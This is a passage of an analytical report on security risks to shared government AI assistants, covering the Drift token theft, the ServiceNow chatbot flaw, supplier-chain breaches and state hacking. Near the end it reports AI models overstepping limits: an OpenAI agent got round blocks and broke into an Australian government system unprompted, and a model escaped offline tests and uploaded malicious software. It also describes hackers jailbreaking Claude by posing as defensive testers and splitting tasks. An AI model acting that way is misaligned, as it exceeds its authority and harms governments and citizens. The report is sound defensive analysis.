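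A token works for whoever holds it. Salesforce checked the administrator's identity at approval and doesn't check it again. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes a related fraud in which callers posing as IT support persuade employees to approve a malicious app. The approved app gets past two-factor authentication and password resets, and its activity looks like a trusted partner's. The Drift thieves didn't need such calls because Drift already held tokens for all its connected customers.

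### The Drift theft

Salesloft, the company that bought Drift in 2024, kept its source code on GitHub. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into its GitHub account in March 2025 and used it until June, downloading code, adding a guest user and setting up automated jobs. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the first activity to 22 March, more than four months before any customer lost data.

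In early September 2025, Salesloft still had not explained how the intruder entered the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment (CyberScoop, *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*). Mandiant's final summary says the intruder used GitHub personal access tokens, another kind of key, to search for secrets, but it doesn't explain where those tokens came from. The attackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they ran TruffleHog, a free program that finds passwords and keys in text, over the stolen code and found the Drift tokens there (*ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*, 2025). Both versions could be true if the code contained keys to the cloud environment, but nobody has confirmed that.

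The thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. According to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves counted each customer's records, exported large volumes of them, and then searched the text for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that they mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins. On 9 August they also used tokens from a second product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

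Cloudflare (2025) gives a detailed timeline of its own breach. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August, listed its contents, and spent part of the next two days studying how the support team worked. One query asked how many requests Salesforce would accept, which Cloudflare thinks helped the intruder avoid detection. After two days of inactivity, the intruder returned and counted the support cases. On 17 August, the intruder used a new network address to copy the text of those cases in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

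Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token on 20 August, which cut off the thieves two days after the last theft that Google had recorded. Cloudflare didn't learn that it was a victim until 23 August. It searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

In its early notices, Salesloft also told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that they were safe. On 28 August, after confirming the email thefts, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, which removed the assistant from all its customers' websites. Salesforce had also cut its connection to Salesloft's main product, where Mandiant found no evidence of a break-in, and restored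 it only on 7 September. A government that shut down a shared assistant in the same way would interrupt service at every connected agency, including those the attacker never reached.

### Who lost data, and how much

Austin Larsen of Google told The Record (*Salesloft*) that he knew of at least 700 victims. A public list, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, gives details for 31 organisations, most of them technology firms and none a government body. Many are security companies, including CyberArk, which protects credentials, and Cato Networks, whose researchers later published the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft's Copilot. The thieves got past these companies' defences by using a valid token from an approved supplier.

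Most affected companies lost business contact details and the text of support requests. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, suffered greater harm because the intruder accessed customers' government IDs, Social Insurance numbers and dates of birth. Dynatrace lost only contact details because it didn't use Salesforce for support cases. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, said that strictly separating its data had kept reports of customers' flaws out of the intruder's reach. The damage therefore varied widely, depending on what each company had let Drift's token access.

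The login company Okta also used Drift, and the thieves tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that the attempts failed because the account accepted connections only from known network addresses. Okta has an interest in telling this story, but Salesloft's notices make it plausible. According to them, all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published set of addresses, so a customer can block a token used from anywhere else.

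Google tracks the thieves as UNC6395, Cloudflare calls them GRUB1, and the FBI describes them as cyber criminals. People who said they belonged to the extortion groups ShinyHunters, Scattered Spider and Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. They also claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records, a figure they had reason to exaggerate. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a government was involved, although Russian intelligence used a software supplier in much the same way in the SolarWinds operation of 2020.

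The stolen data remained useful to attackers after Salesloft cancelled the tokens. In 2026 ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for an attack on Telus Digital, a contractor that runs call centres, AI chatbots and fraud-prevention services for other companies. The group told BleepingComputer that it got in with Google Cloud credentials it had found in the Drift data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Reuters saw samples with personal information from at least two dozen of Telus's business customers. If the group's account is true, a company that had never used Drift could lose data because its contractor's credentials were in another company's support records.

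A shared government assistant that logs in to each agency with its own token would carry the same risk as Drift, with agencies in place of companies. If agencies accept only short-lived tokens, each issued for one signed-in person, a thief who steals one gets only that person's files. Someone who broke into the assistant's token store would get the files of everyone signed in at the time, which is serious but much less than the whole database. Mary Bati's account of America.gov's next phase, as FedScoop reported it, covers the login but not the tokens behind it.

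### A flaw in a chatbot platform

An attacker can also get in without stealing a credential if the platform doesn't check credentials properly. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations, including many government agencies, use to run help desks and office procedures. Its products include a chatbot called Virtual Agent and AI agents that carry out tasks. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, reported a flaw that let an outsider impersonate any employee in a conversation with the chatbot.

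Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reports AppOmni's finding that an attacker with no login could use just an employee's email address to make ServiceNow's AI agents act as that employee. If the employee was an administrator, the attacker could create a hidden account for later use. Officials' email addresses are rarely secret, and many agencies build them from names in a fixed pattern.

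On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts and sent the fix to partners and to customers who run the software themselves, according to The Hacker News (2026). It published an advisory in January 2026 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, the public vulnerability record, classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The agents could do more than their task required, so an attacker could use the failure to check identity to take over the system.

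Each ServiceNow customer has its own copy of the system, so BodySnatcher did not open one customer's data to another, and an attacker would have had to repeat the attack on each copy. Repeating it would have been easy, though, because the same method worked everywhere. ServiceNow could update most of the customers it hosts at once. Customers who ran their own copies had to install the update themselves, and some probably took longer. This supports the argument that a well-run central service can fix a weakness faster than many small teams.

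Other platforms keep many customers' records in one database and separate them only by software. Each request includes a customer or file number, and the software is supposed to check that the user is allowed to see that record. If a programmer forgets the check, anyone with a valid login can change the number and read another customer's file. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, lists this kind of tampering among the major causes of private-sector breaches in 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches emergency response as AI-powered hacking surges*. Weak access controls and misconfigured data visibility settings were the most common causes. If a shared assistant stores several agencies' conversations in the same database, one such mistake could expose them.

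### Getting into a supplier through its own suppliers

The firms that supply government assistants depend on suppliers of their own. In early October 2026 the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic, whose Claude model answers questions in GOV.UK Chat, that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Former DOGE staff founded the start-up, which sells cyber attack and defence services to the US government.

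Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's systems and failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to get in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Cathedral argued that ordinary office software can compromise even the most advanced organisations.

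Anthropic confirmed the entry but described it as narrower. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but could not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or the model itself. Anthropic also said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. According to the Inc. Russia summary of the Washington Post's report, Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers had confirmed the repairs, and found no sign of anyone else using the flaws.

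Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as industry practice requires. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells security to federal agencies and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, read the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

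Neither side disputes that the direct attempts failed and the indirect route worked. The consequences for GOV.UK Chat look small, because its copy of Claude runs in the government's own account and the systems Cathedral entered were for sales and staff. A criminal with the same access could still have used customers' contact details to write convincing emails to officials.

Supplier chains can be longer than this. Earlier in 2026, unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, with the help of information from a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces Mercor's breach to one at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, and LiteLLM's breach, allegedly, to false security certifications from a fourth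 company, Delve. An agency that checked only the company it had a contract with would have missed the other three companies.

The chain of suppliers also changes during a contract. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new companies that would process data for its services, including Drift, and one of the three supplies another chatbot. Customers have to assess each new company, and they may overlook an announcement.

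### One assistant or twenty

Supporters of connecting agencies argue that one well-defended system is safer than many weak ones. Simple arithmetic shows how much safer it would have to be. The figures here are illustrative round numbers, not measurements of any real assistant.

Suppose twenty agencies each run a separate assistant, and each has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach that year is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). On average, one agency a year suffers a breach (20 × 0.05).

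Now suppose the twenty agencies share one assistant, and a breach of it reaches all of them. If its yearly chance of a breach is *q*, the average number of agencies breached per year is 20*q*. At *q* = 5% this is one, the same as with separate assistants, so the shared assistant only has to be as safe as a single agency's to match that average. The yearly chance of at least one breach falls from 64% to 5%, but each breach reaches twenty agencies instead of one.

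Stolen records are worth more in combination, as critics of connecting agencies point out, so twenty breaches in one year are probably more than twenty times as bad as one. Counting the agencies breached misses this. Twenty sets of records make 190 possible pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of sets.

Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of agencies breached. For the separate assistants, the average of that square is the squared average, 1, plus the variance, 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95, for a total of 1.95. For the shared assistant it is 400*q*, where *q* is the chance that the assistant is breached. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.49%, so to do no more harm on average, the shared assistant has to be about a tenth as likely to be breached as each separate one.

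The result depends heavily on the assumption that a breach reaches everyone. The table shows the yearly breach probability at which the shared assistant and the twenty separate ones do the same average harm.

| Agencies that a breach of the shared assistant reaches | Break-even if harm grows in proportion | Break-even if harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 0.49% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.95% |
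| 5 | 20% | 7.8% |

If builders can confine any breach to five agencies, a shared assistant can be somewhat less secure than a separate one and still be safer overall, even when harm grows with the square of the number of agencies breached. Separate tokens for each agency or citizen would limit breaches in this way. Cutting the number of agencies a breach reaches by three quarters is probably easier than making a breach ten times less likely. Quicker repairs, such as those Britain's central vulnerability service has achieved, don't stop a thief with a valid token.

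The 64% and the 1.95 assume that breaches are independent, though the average of one breached agency holds either way. If all twenty separate assistants came from one supplier, and a break-in there opened all of them, they would fail together with a 5% chance. The shared assistant would then break even at 5% under either rule for harm. A much weaker link, with a correlation of 0.1 between one agency's breach and another's, raises the break-even under the square rule from 0.49% to about 0.9%. Drift's customers had each signed their own contract and connected their own Salesforce account, but at least 700 of them lost data through that one supplier. Agencies that buy twenty assistants from one firm may therefore have the inconvenience of separate systems and get little extra protection from them.

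The square rule can also favour the shared assistant too much, because it assumes that records stolen from separate agencies in the same year end up together. If different thieves take them and never pool them, each breach does one unit of harm, the average yearly harm is 1 instead of 1.95, and the break-even falls to 0.25%. On the other hand, many agencies hold few records that a thief could usefully combine with others. Adding a fisheries office to an assistant that already serves the tax and health agencies barely increases the harm, which would favour the shared design.

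The 5% chance of a breach might also rise as the assistant grows, however good its defenders are, because attackers have reason to spend longer on a system that lets them reach twenty agencies.

### Depending on a foreign supplier

A government can also lose its assistant without a break-in if the supplier withdraws the model or another government forces it to. President Lee has cited this risk as a reason for building South Korea's public AI at home. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us", he told the cabinet on 1 December. He referred to a breach involving Claude Mythos, but CNA did not specify which one.

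Two incidents could fit. One is the unauthorised use of Mythos through the breach at Mercor. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed in July, the company's models reached the internet during security tests that should have been offline. According to GovTech, one of the models, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public download site, and fifteen systems downloaded it within about an hour. Neither incident is known to have exposed Korean government data.

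Lee's earlier remarks suggest that he was at least as worried about losing access. On 16 July he talked about the "Mythos shock" and about American export controls, which had cut foreign users off from the model and had only recently been partly eased by Washington. He compared the situation to having someone else guard the front gate, who might take offence, throw it open and walk away. He said South Korea should prepare as if its access were blocked (OhmyNews' *배경훈 "GPU 1만 장 지원하면 우리도 '미토스급' AI 만든다"*). Segye Ilbo's *“국산 AI, 많이 쓸수록 혜택”… 李 ‘데이터 배당’ 제안*, on the December meeting, reports a similar concern that foreign companies would capture the market and then stop their service, which could disrupt public administration and defence.

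On that reading the argument is strong. The American controls showed that a government can lose access to a foreign model through no fault of its own. Domestic suppliers are also subject to Korean courts and inspectors. But Mythos matters to Lee mainly as a tool for finding software weaknesses before attackers do, and a chatbot for taxes and certificates can't replace it. Science minister Bae admitted in July that Korea's own models were not yet good enough for that job. He thought they could match Mythos if the government gave the developers about 10,000 advanced chips instead of the 753 each was getting. Those chips are Nvidia's B200, so Korea would then depend on American hardware instead of a foreign model.

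Using a domestic supplier also does little to prevent the thefts described above. South Korea's privacy regulator received 1,019 reports of personal data breaches between January and October 2026 (about 102 a month), compared with 447 in all of 2025 (about 37 a month). Public bodies accounted for 271 of the 2026 reports and private organisations for 748. The regulator noted a sharp rise in cases where hackers used stolen accounts or access keys, as the Drift thieves did. It also noted cases where hackers attacked contractors' servers or forgotten test machines.

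These figures count reports, not records or people, and some of the rise may reflect better detection. They also don't identify the suppliers of the breached systems, so they can't show whether Korean suppliers are better or worse than foreign ones. They do show that data held by Korean organisations has still been breached. In the public sector, the most common cause was staff mishandling information, for example by emailing a document to the wrong person or posting it on a public message board, and a Korean-built model would not prevent that.

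The planned service would give Korean firms a lot to protect. Bae told the cabinet that people would be able to deal with taxes, resident registration and applications to government schemes in one place, and that the finished version might take until the end of 2027. Ministries will link their own AI services to it, drawn from a programme of 46 projects at 27 public bodies, according to Pressian's *'외국 AI 90% 성능, 공짜로 쓴다'…"12월 15일 '모두의 AI' 정식 서비스"*. Having three groups of companies build the service should help if one withdraws, but it will help against theft only if each group has its own credentials and the public bodies can cancel one group's access without cutting off the others.

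Governments that keep a foreign model can reduce the risk by making it replaceable. GOV.UK Chat's search index and safety checks are separate from the Claude model, so GDS could in principle switch to another model, and America.gov already uses two. But after a sudden withdrawal, officials would have to restore the service quickly with a model they had hardly tested, which might be more vulnerable to hidden instructions than the old one.

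## Whether state cyber units would attack these assistants

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state cyber unit has attacked a shared assistant. This is only weak evidence that none has tried. Most of these assistants are less than a year old, and the versions with the most to steal are still only planned. Few public bodies monitor their AI systems closely enough to notice a planted instruction, and governments often don't disclose the spying they discover. Any estimate of whether state units would attack therefore has to rest on what they want, what they have broken into before and what tools they use now.

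### The nearest case and the warnings

The closest known case is a breach of an unclassified system shared by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reported on 24 November that the two bodies had found the breach. Analysts use such systems to study public and commercial information, such as news, satellite images and paid data feeds. Nothing public describes this one as an AI assistant, but like a shared assistant, it serves more than one body. Information from others, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, may also have leaked, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials now think hackers tied to China were most likely responsible.

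Warnings about attacks on government AI itself are easier to find than examples of them. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), written for American state and local governments, reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal information and enter systems. Former military officials told Marine Corps Times that they expect hostile states to try it on military chatbots. One of them, Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli army cyber unit, compared a hijacked assistant to "having a spy in your ranks". He co-founded a company that looks for such flaws, so he has a financial interest in the issue.

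Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service takes a calmer view in *What should we know about AI risks?*, which sorts the dangers into data leaks, faulty training, cyberattacks, misinformation and manipulation. The paper recommends limiting a model's access to sensitive systems but gives no example of a state attacking a government's own assistant. Estonia borders Russia and is building one of the world's most ambitious assistant networks, so the service would have good reason to publicise such a case if it had one it could discuss.

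States routinely attack other governments' systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles about four nationally significant incidents a week, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in 2026 that hostile governments were behind most of them (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). The open question is whether an assistant would offer state cyber units anything they cannot get more easily elsewhere.

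### What a state unit could want

Intelligence services collect personal records to find people they can recruit, blackmail or expose. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed the theft of background-check files on about 21.5 million people, which American officials linked to China. An assistant that only reads public pages has no such records to steal, but the planned versions of America.gov, Bürokratt and South Korea's AI for All would connect to tax, health and identity records. How much a spy could take through them depends on the assistant's credentials. An assistant limited to the signed-in user's rights would expose one file at a time. That limit is less of an obstacle to spies than to thieves who want millions of records, because spies often want particular people's files.

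State hackers may value the questions officials ask an assistant as much as the officials' files. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that an intruder who can see what analysts search for learns American priorities and blind spots "without ever touching a classified file". Staff platforms such as Japan's Gennai and South Korea's would be the best targets for this. For example, a ministry's questions in the week before a trade negotiation could reveal its position. The public's questions are less valuable in bulk, but a government that pursues its exiles might want to know who has asked GOV.UK Chat about asylum. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions for 12 months, and its filter can miss names.

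A state that wanted to alter answers would find assistants read by the general public the most useful targets. It could pollute a source page or use the operator's own access to change voting instructions or emergency advice. But the more people read a false answer, the sooner someone complains. A false line in one official's briefing would reach fewer people but might last longer, so staff platforms are attractive targets here too. NCSC-IE describes a subtler scenario, in which consultants choose a diplomatic service's model on cost and performance and don't notice that it favours a foreign state's view of the world. The service then gets slanted advice without any break-in. In another NCSC-IE scenario, a state-sponsored group tries to damage public trust by tampering with a hospital's diagnostic tool so that it leaks patients' data and gives wrong diagnoses.

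A state unit might also use the assistant as a route into other systems. Networks like Bürokratt and single entry points like America.gov are suitable for this because agencies have to accept requests that come through them. Their suppliers could also provide a way in. The Financial Times reported on 4 December, citing security reviews, that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to sophisticated Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the Rand Corporation, a research institute, had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). State-aligned hackers already work through software suppliers. In 2025, North Korea's Lazarus Group published malicious code packages and used fake job interviews to get programmers to install them.

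Some states may just want to shut the service down. Any assistant that acts as a single entry point to government would be a suitable target, and an outage would do more damage as people forgot the older ways of reaching an office. America.gov leaves agencies' own websites, phone lines and counters open, which would limit the damage for as long as agencies keep staffing them.

### Three operations against shared systems

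State cyber units have repeatedly attacked a shared supplier, login system or database to reach many organizations at once. The operations below took place before governments began connecting agencies through AI, and none involved a chatbot.

| Operation | Who governments blame | Way in | Reach | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR | Tampered updates to network-management software | About 18,000 customers received the updates; the intruders went further at nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies | About nine months |
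| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | A group that US officials tie to the Chinese state | Login tokens forged with a stolen key | 22 organisations and more than 500 people | About one month |
| Ukraine's state registers, December 2024 | Russia; Ukraine's security service suspected military intelligence | No official account; a pro-Russian group claimed it entered through the state enterprise that runs the registers | About 60 registers, with full recovery taking about a month | The outage revealed it |

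The intruders who breached SolarWinds inserted malicious code into Orion, the company's network monitoring program. Customers installed the code themselves because it came in an update with the company's genuine digital signature. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted the intruders, who chose to pursue fewer than one in a hundred of the customers that had installed it. A state unit that got into a shared assistant might likewise concentrate on two or three of the connected organizations. The number of agencies it could reach would then overstate how many it stole from and understate the harm to each.

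The security firm FireEye, not a government agency, discovered that operation after noticing that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. By then the intruders had been inside federal networks for months, and in some of those networks they had forged login tokens that made them look like ordinary staff.

The 2023 theft is the closest parallel to an attack on a shared login. A service that signs people in to many websites puts a cryptographic signature on each login token, and the websites trust any token with a valid signature. Someone who steals the signing key can therefore forge tokens for any user. The Chinese group had obtained an old Microsoft key meant for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed tokens signed with it to open organisations' mailboxes too. The group read the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador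 to China, Nicholas Burns, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

Login.gov also confirms users' identities to many agencies, so a stolen signing key would be just as serious there. It gives each user a different identifier for each agency, which would help because a forger would need to know the right one. This would not help if the agency matched people by something easier to find, such as an email address. No theft of a Login.gov signing key is publicly known.

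The State Department caught the 2023 intruders because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mail. Customers without those logs could not have seen the same activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, called the intrusion preventable. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

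In Ukraine the attackers wanted to cause damage. The registers of births, marriages, property and companies went down on 19 December 2024, and services that depended on them stopped, including some in Diia, the government's phone app. People could not register a property sale or a new business in the usual way. The app itself had not failed, but it gave people one convenient way to reach databases that could all stop together. America.gov would depend on its agencies' systems in the same way.

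Russia did this during a war, so the two spying operations are better guides to what states do in peacetime. Governments expect espionage from each other and usually tolerate it. Asked about the recent breaches, President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us", according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Stopping another country's pensions would invite a much harsher response. State cyber units are therefore more likely to steal records and secretly read officials' questions than to commit sabotage, at least until relations collapse.

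### How state units use AI in attacks

State cyber units started using language models early, mostly as an aid. In June 2025 OpenAI shut down ten malicious networks, and OECD's *State-Sponsored Hackers Exploit AI Tools for Global Cybercrime and Disinformation* (2025) reports that groups backed by China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had used tools such as ChatGPT for attacks, fake profiles and fraud. In its review that autumn, the NCSC said actors linked to the same four countries used language models to evade detection, among other things (The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK after record online attacks*).

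In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 targets around the world, including government agencies, and that a few of the attacks succeeded (Claims Journal, 2026). The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions, such as whether to start using stolen credentials. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented credentials that didn't work. Outside researchers complained that the company had released few technical details they could check.

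Hackers outside state cyber units also steal government data. Between December 2025 and January 2026, hackers used Claude and sometimes ChatGPT to find weaknesses in Mexican government agencies and write code to exploit them, and stole 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data (OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026)). Anthropic banned the accounts. A state unit could evidently steal similar data from separate agencies, even if no assistant connected them.

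Over the next year, attackers did even less of the work themselves and no longer needed to fool a supplier's safeguards. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese engineer released Artex, a tool that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in, to help defenders test their own systems. Hackers adapted it. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the tool has no model of its own and uses whichever outside model the attacker connects. The engineer took the code down in October, but copies still circulate.

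The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that intruders using Artex had in some cases gained administrator access in less than three hours. Researchers had by then found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI expected the true number to be higher (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*). Microsoft reported that a China-aligned group had used Artex against hundreds of organisations. Its list of state-aligned Artex users includes Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, according to Constantin. Google described Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI platforms to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

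Officials then told the New York Times that China-linked hackers using Artex had most likely breached the CIA's system, and had probably also entered the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use. The officials thought AI had let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but could not say how much the breaches mattered. China's embassy denied involvement.

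An agency that took a month to find an intruder in 2023 did well by the standards of the time. But an attacker who gains administrator access in three hours can take what they want before anyone reads the logs. Limits on a shared assistant therefore have to be in place before an intruder arrives, because staff will rarely have time to impose them afterwards.

The strongest models can do more than Artex has shown so far. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Peter Haigh of the NCSC pointed out that the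 result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. State units may not have such a model today, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the best.

### Why a state unit might choose another target

All these uses of AI target ordinary systems, which is the best reason to doubt that assistants will attract much attention from state units. A state unit has a budget and superiors who want results. If the same ministry has an old, unpatched server, breaking into it is cheaper and more predictable than getting a language model to leak data.

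The NCSC's evidence supports this. The centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that none of the exploited weaknesses was new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the centre's view that the tools give attackers "no new capability". They are faster and cheaper than a person, search exhaustively and don't tire. The centre adds that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

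Today's public assistants hold little beyond public pages and a record of what people have asked. A state cyber unit that took control of one could alter its answers for a while, but its government's propaganda outlets reach large audiences without risking discovery.

Prompt injection also has drawbacks for professional spies. It works only some of the time, and each failure may leave the hidden instruction in a file for an investigator to read. A unit that gets caught can lose an operation that took months to prepare. But an instruction hidden in a grant application costs almost nothing to send, and the sender can use a false name. A unit could try hundreds of them without exposing its better methods.

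Artex is fast but not stealthy. Joe Lin, whose company Twenty makes offensive cyber tools for the US, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers who move this fast are "trading off on stealth". The NCSC also finds such tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be quieter. A unit that wanted to read officials' questions for a year would be unlikely to start by flooding their platform with attacks, but it might do so if it wanted one quick copy of a database.

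Still, the NCSC's argument is only partly reassuring for shared assistants. It lists leaked credentials, poorly protected APIs and configuration mistakes as weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Connecting twenty agencies requires many new APIs and credentials. The centre says AI can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An attacker who found one could get in much as the Drift thieves did.

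Shared systems also spread problems among their members when no AI is involved. Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025) reports that four London councils suffered cyber attacks in November 2025, and that three of them share an IT service.

State units will very probably attack shared assistants that can open personal records or act for officials, because they already attack comparable systems that offer them less. They are more likely to start with a stolen credential, a weak API or a supplier than with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the assistant reads. Prompt injection becomes the better choice where the ordinary routes are closed, as on South Korea's isolated network, where a letter from a member of the public may be one of the few things that gets in from outside. Assistants that only answer from public pages will almost certainly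 be probed, but a serious state operation against them is unlikely.

Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, who studies Chinese hacking, told the New York Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers" to adopt a better tool. If an easy way to exploit government assistants appears, a state may use it soon after.

### Two intrusions and the difficulty of naming a culprit

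Even if a break-in at an assistant is proven, investigators might not be able to tell whether a state was behind it. They usually compare the attacker's tools, rented servers, choice of targets and working hours with those of earlier attacks, and spy agencies may add intercepted messages. Comparing tools doesn't help when the attacker uses a public one like Artex, because criminals and state groups run the same code, and comparing working hours doesn't help when agents work around the clock.

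The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British benefits and pensions, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took several services offline as a precaution. By Saturday it had confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access (Pylas 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued. The department restored Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, the following week, and the state pension and child maintenance platforms about a week after the attack (LBC, *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*).

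On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the DWP hack was AI-enabled. Downing Street was more cautious, saying that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that by 1 December the government had not explained how the attackers got in, whether AI helped people or ran the intrusion itself, which agency had made the assessment, or who was responsible. A minister would not rule out state involvement but did not allege it.

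The possible motives don't show whether a state was responsible either. A hostile state might want the records of millions of claimants or want to disrupt the welfare system, while a criminal gang might want the same records to commit fraud or to demand money for not publishing them. DWP had found no evidence that customers' data was lost, though some of the affected systems held personal data and the investigation was still running. The department switched off its own services to protect them, so an intruder who is detected can interrupt a government service without disabling it directly.

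Canada had a similar case in the same week. On 25 November it found a breach of the online system that handles permits to export military and other controlled goods, and it later counted 4,600 affected people or organisations and 125,000 documents. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that officials suspect the attackers used AI tools, but were still contacting users and promising more information. Records of who buys a country's weapons would probably interest spies, but they would also interest smugglers and extortionists, so the choice of target gives some reason to suspect a state but doesn't show that one was responsible.

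In the Australian case, someone entered the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, read files that were not public and wrote files of their own. Three other government systems may also have been affected. There was no ransom demand, which investigators often take as a sign of espionage, but that suspicion would have been wrong here.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system without being told to. OpenAI's models were looking up answers to questions about Australian health spending during an internal test, and they got round the blocks they met. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, so the responsible minister heard five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 23 September, according to CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first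 known AI hack of a government system* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, and the defence minister called the impact relatively minor.

Australia learned who was behind the intrusion into a health system because OpenAI examined its own records and admitted responsibility, which a state cyber unit won't do. If OpenAI had kept quiet, investigators would have found traces of a capable intruder and no innocent explanation for them.

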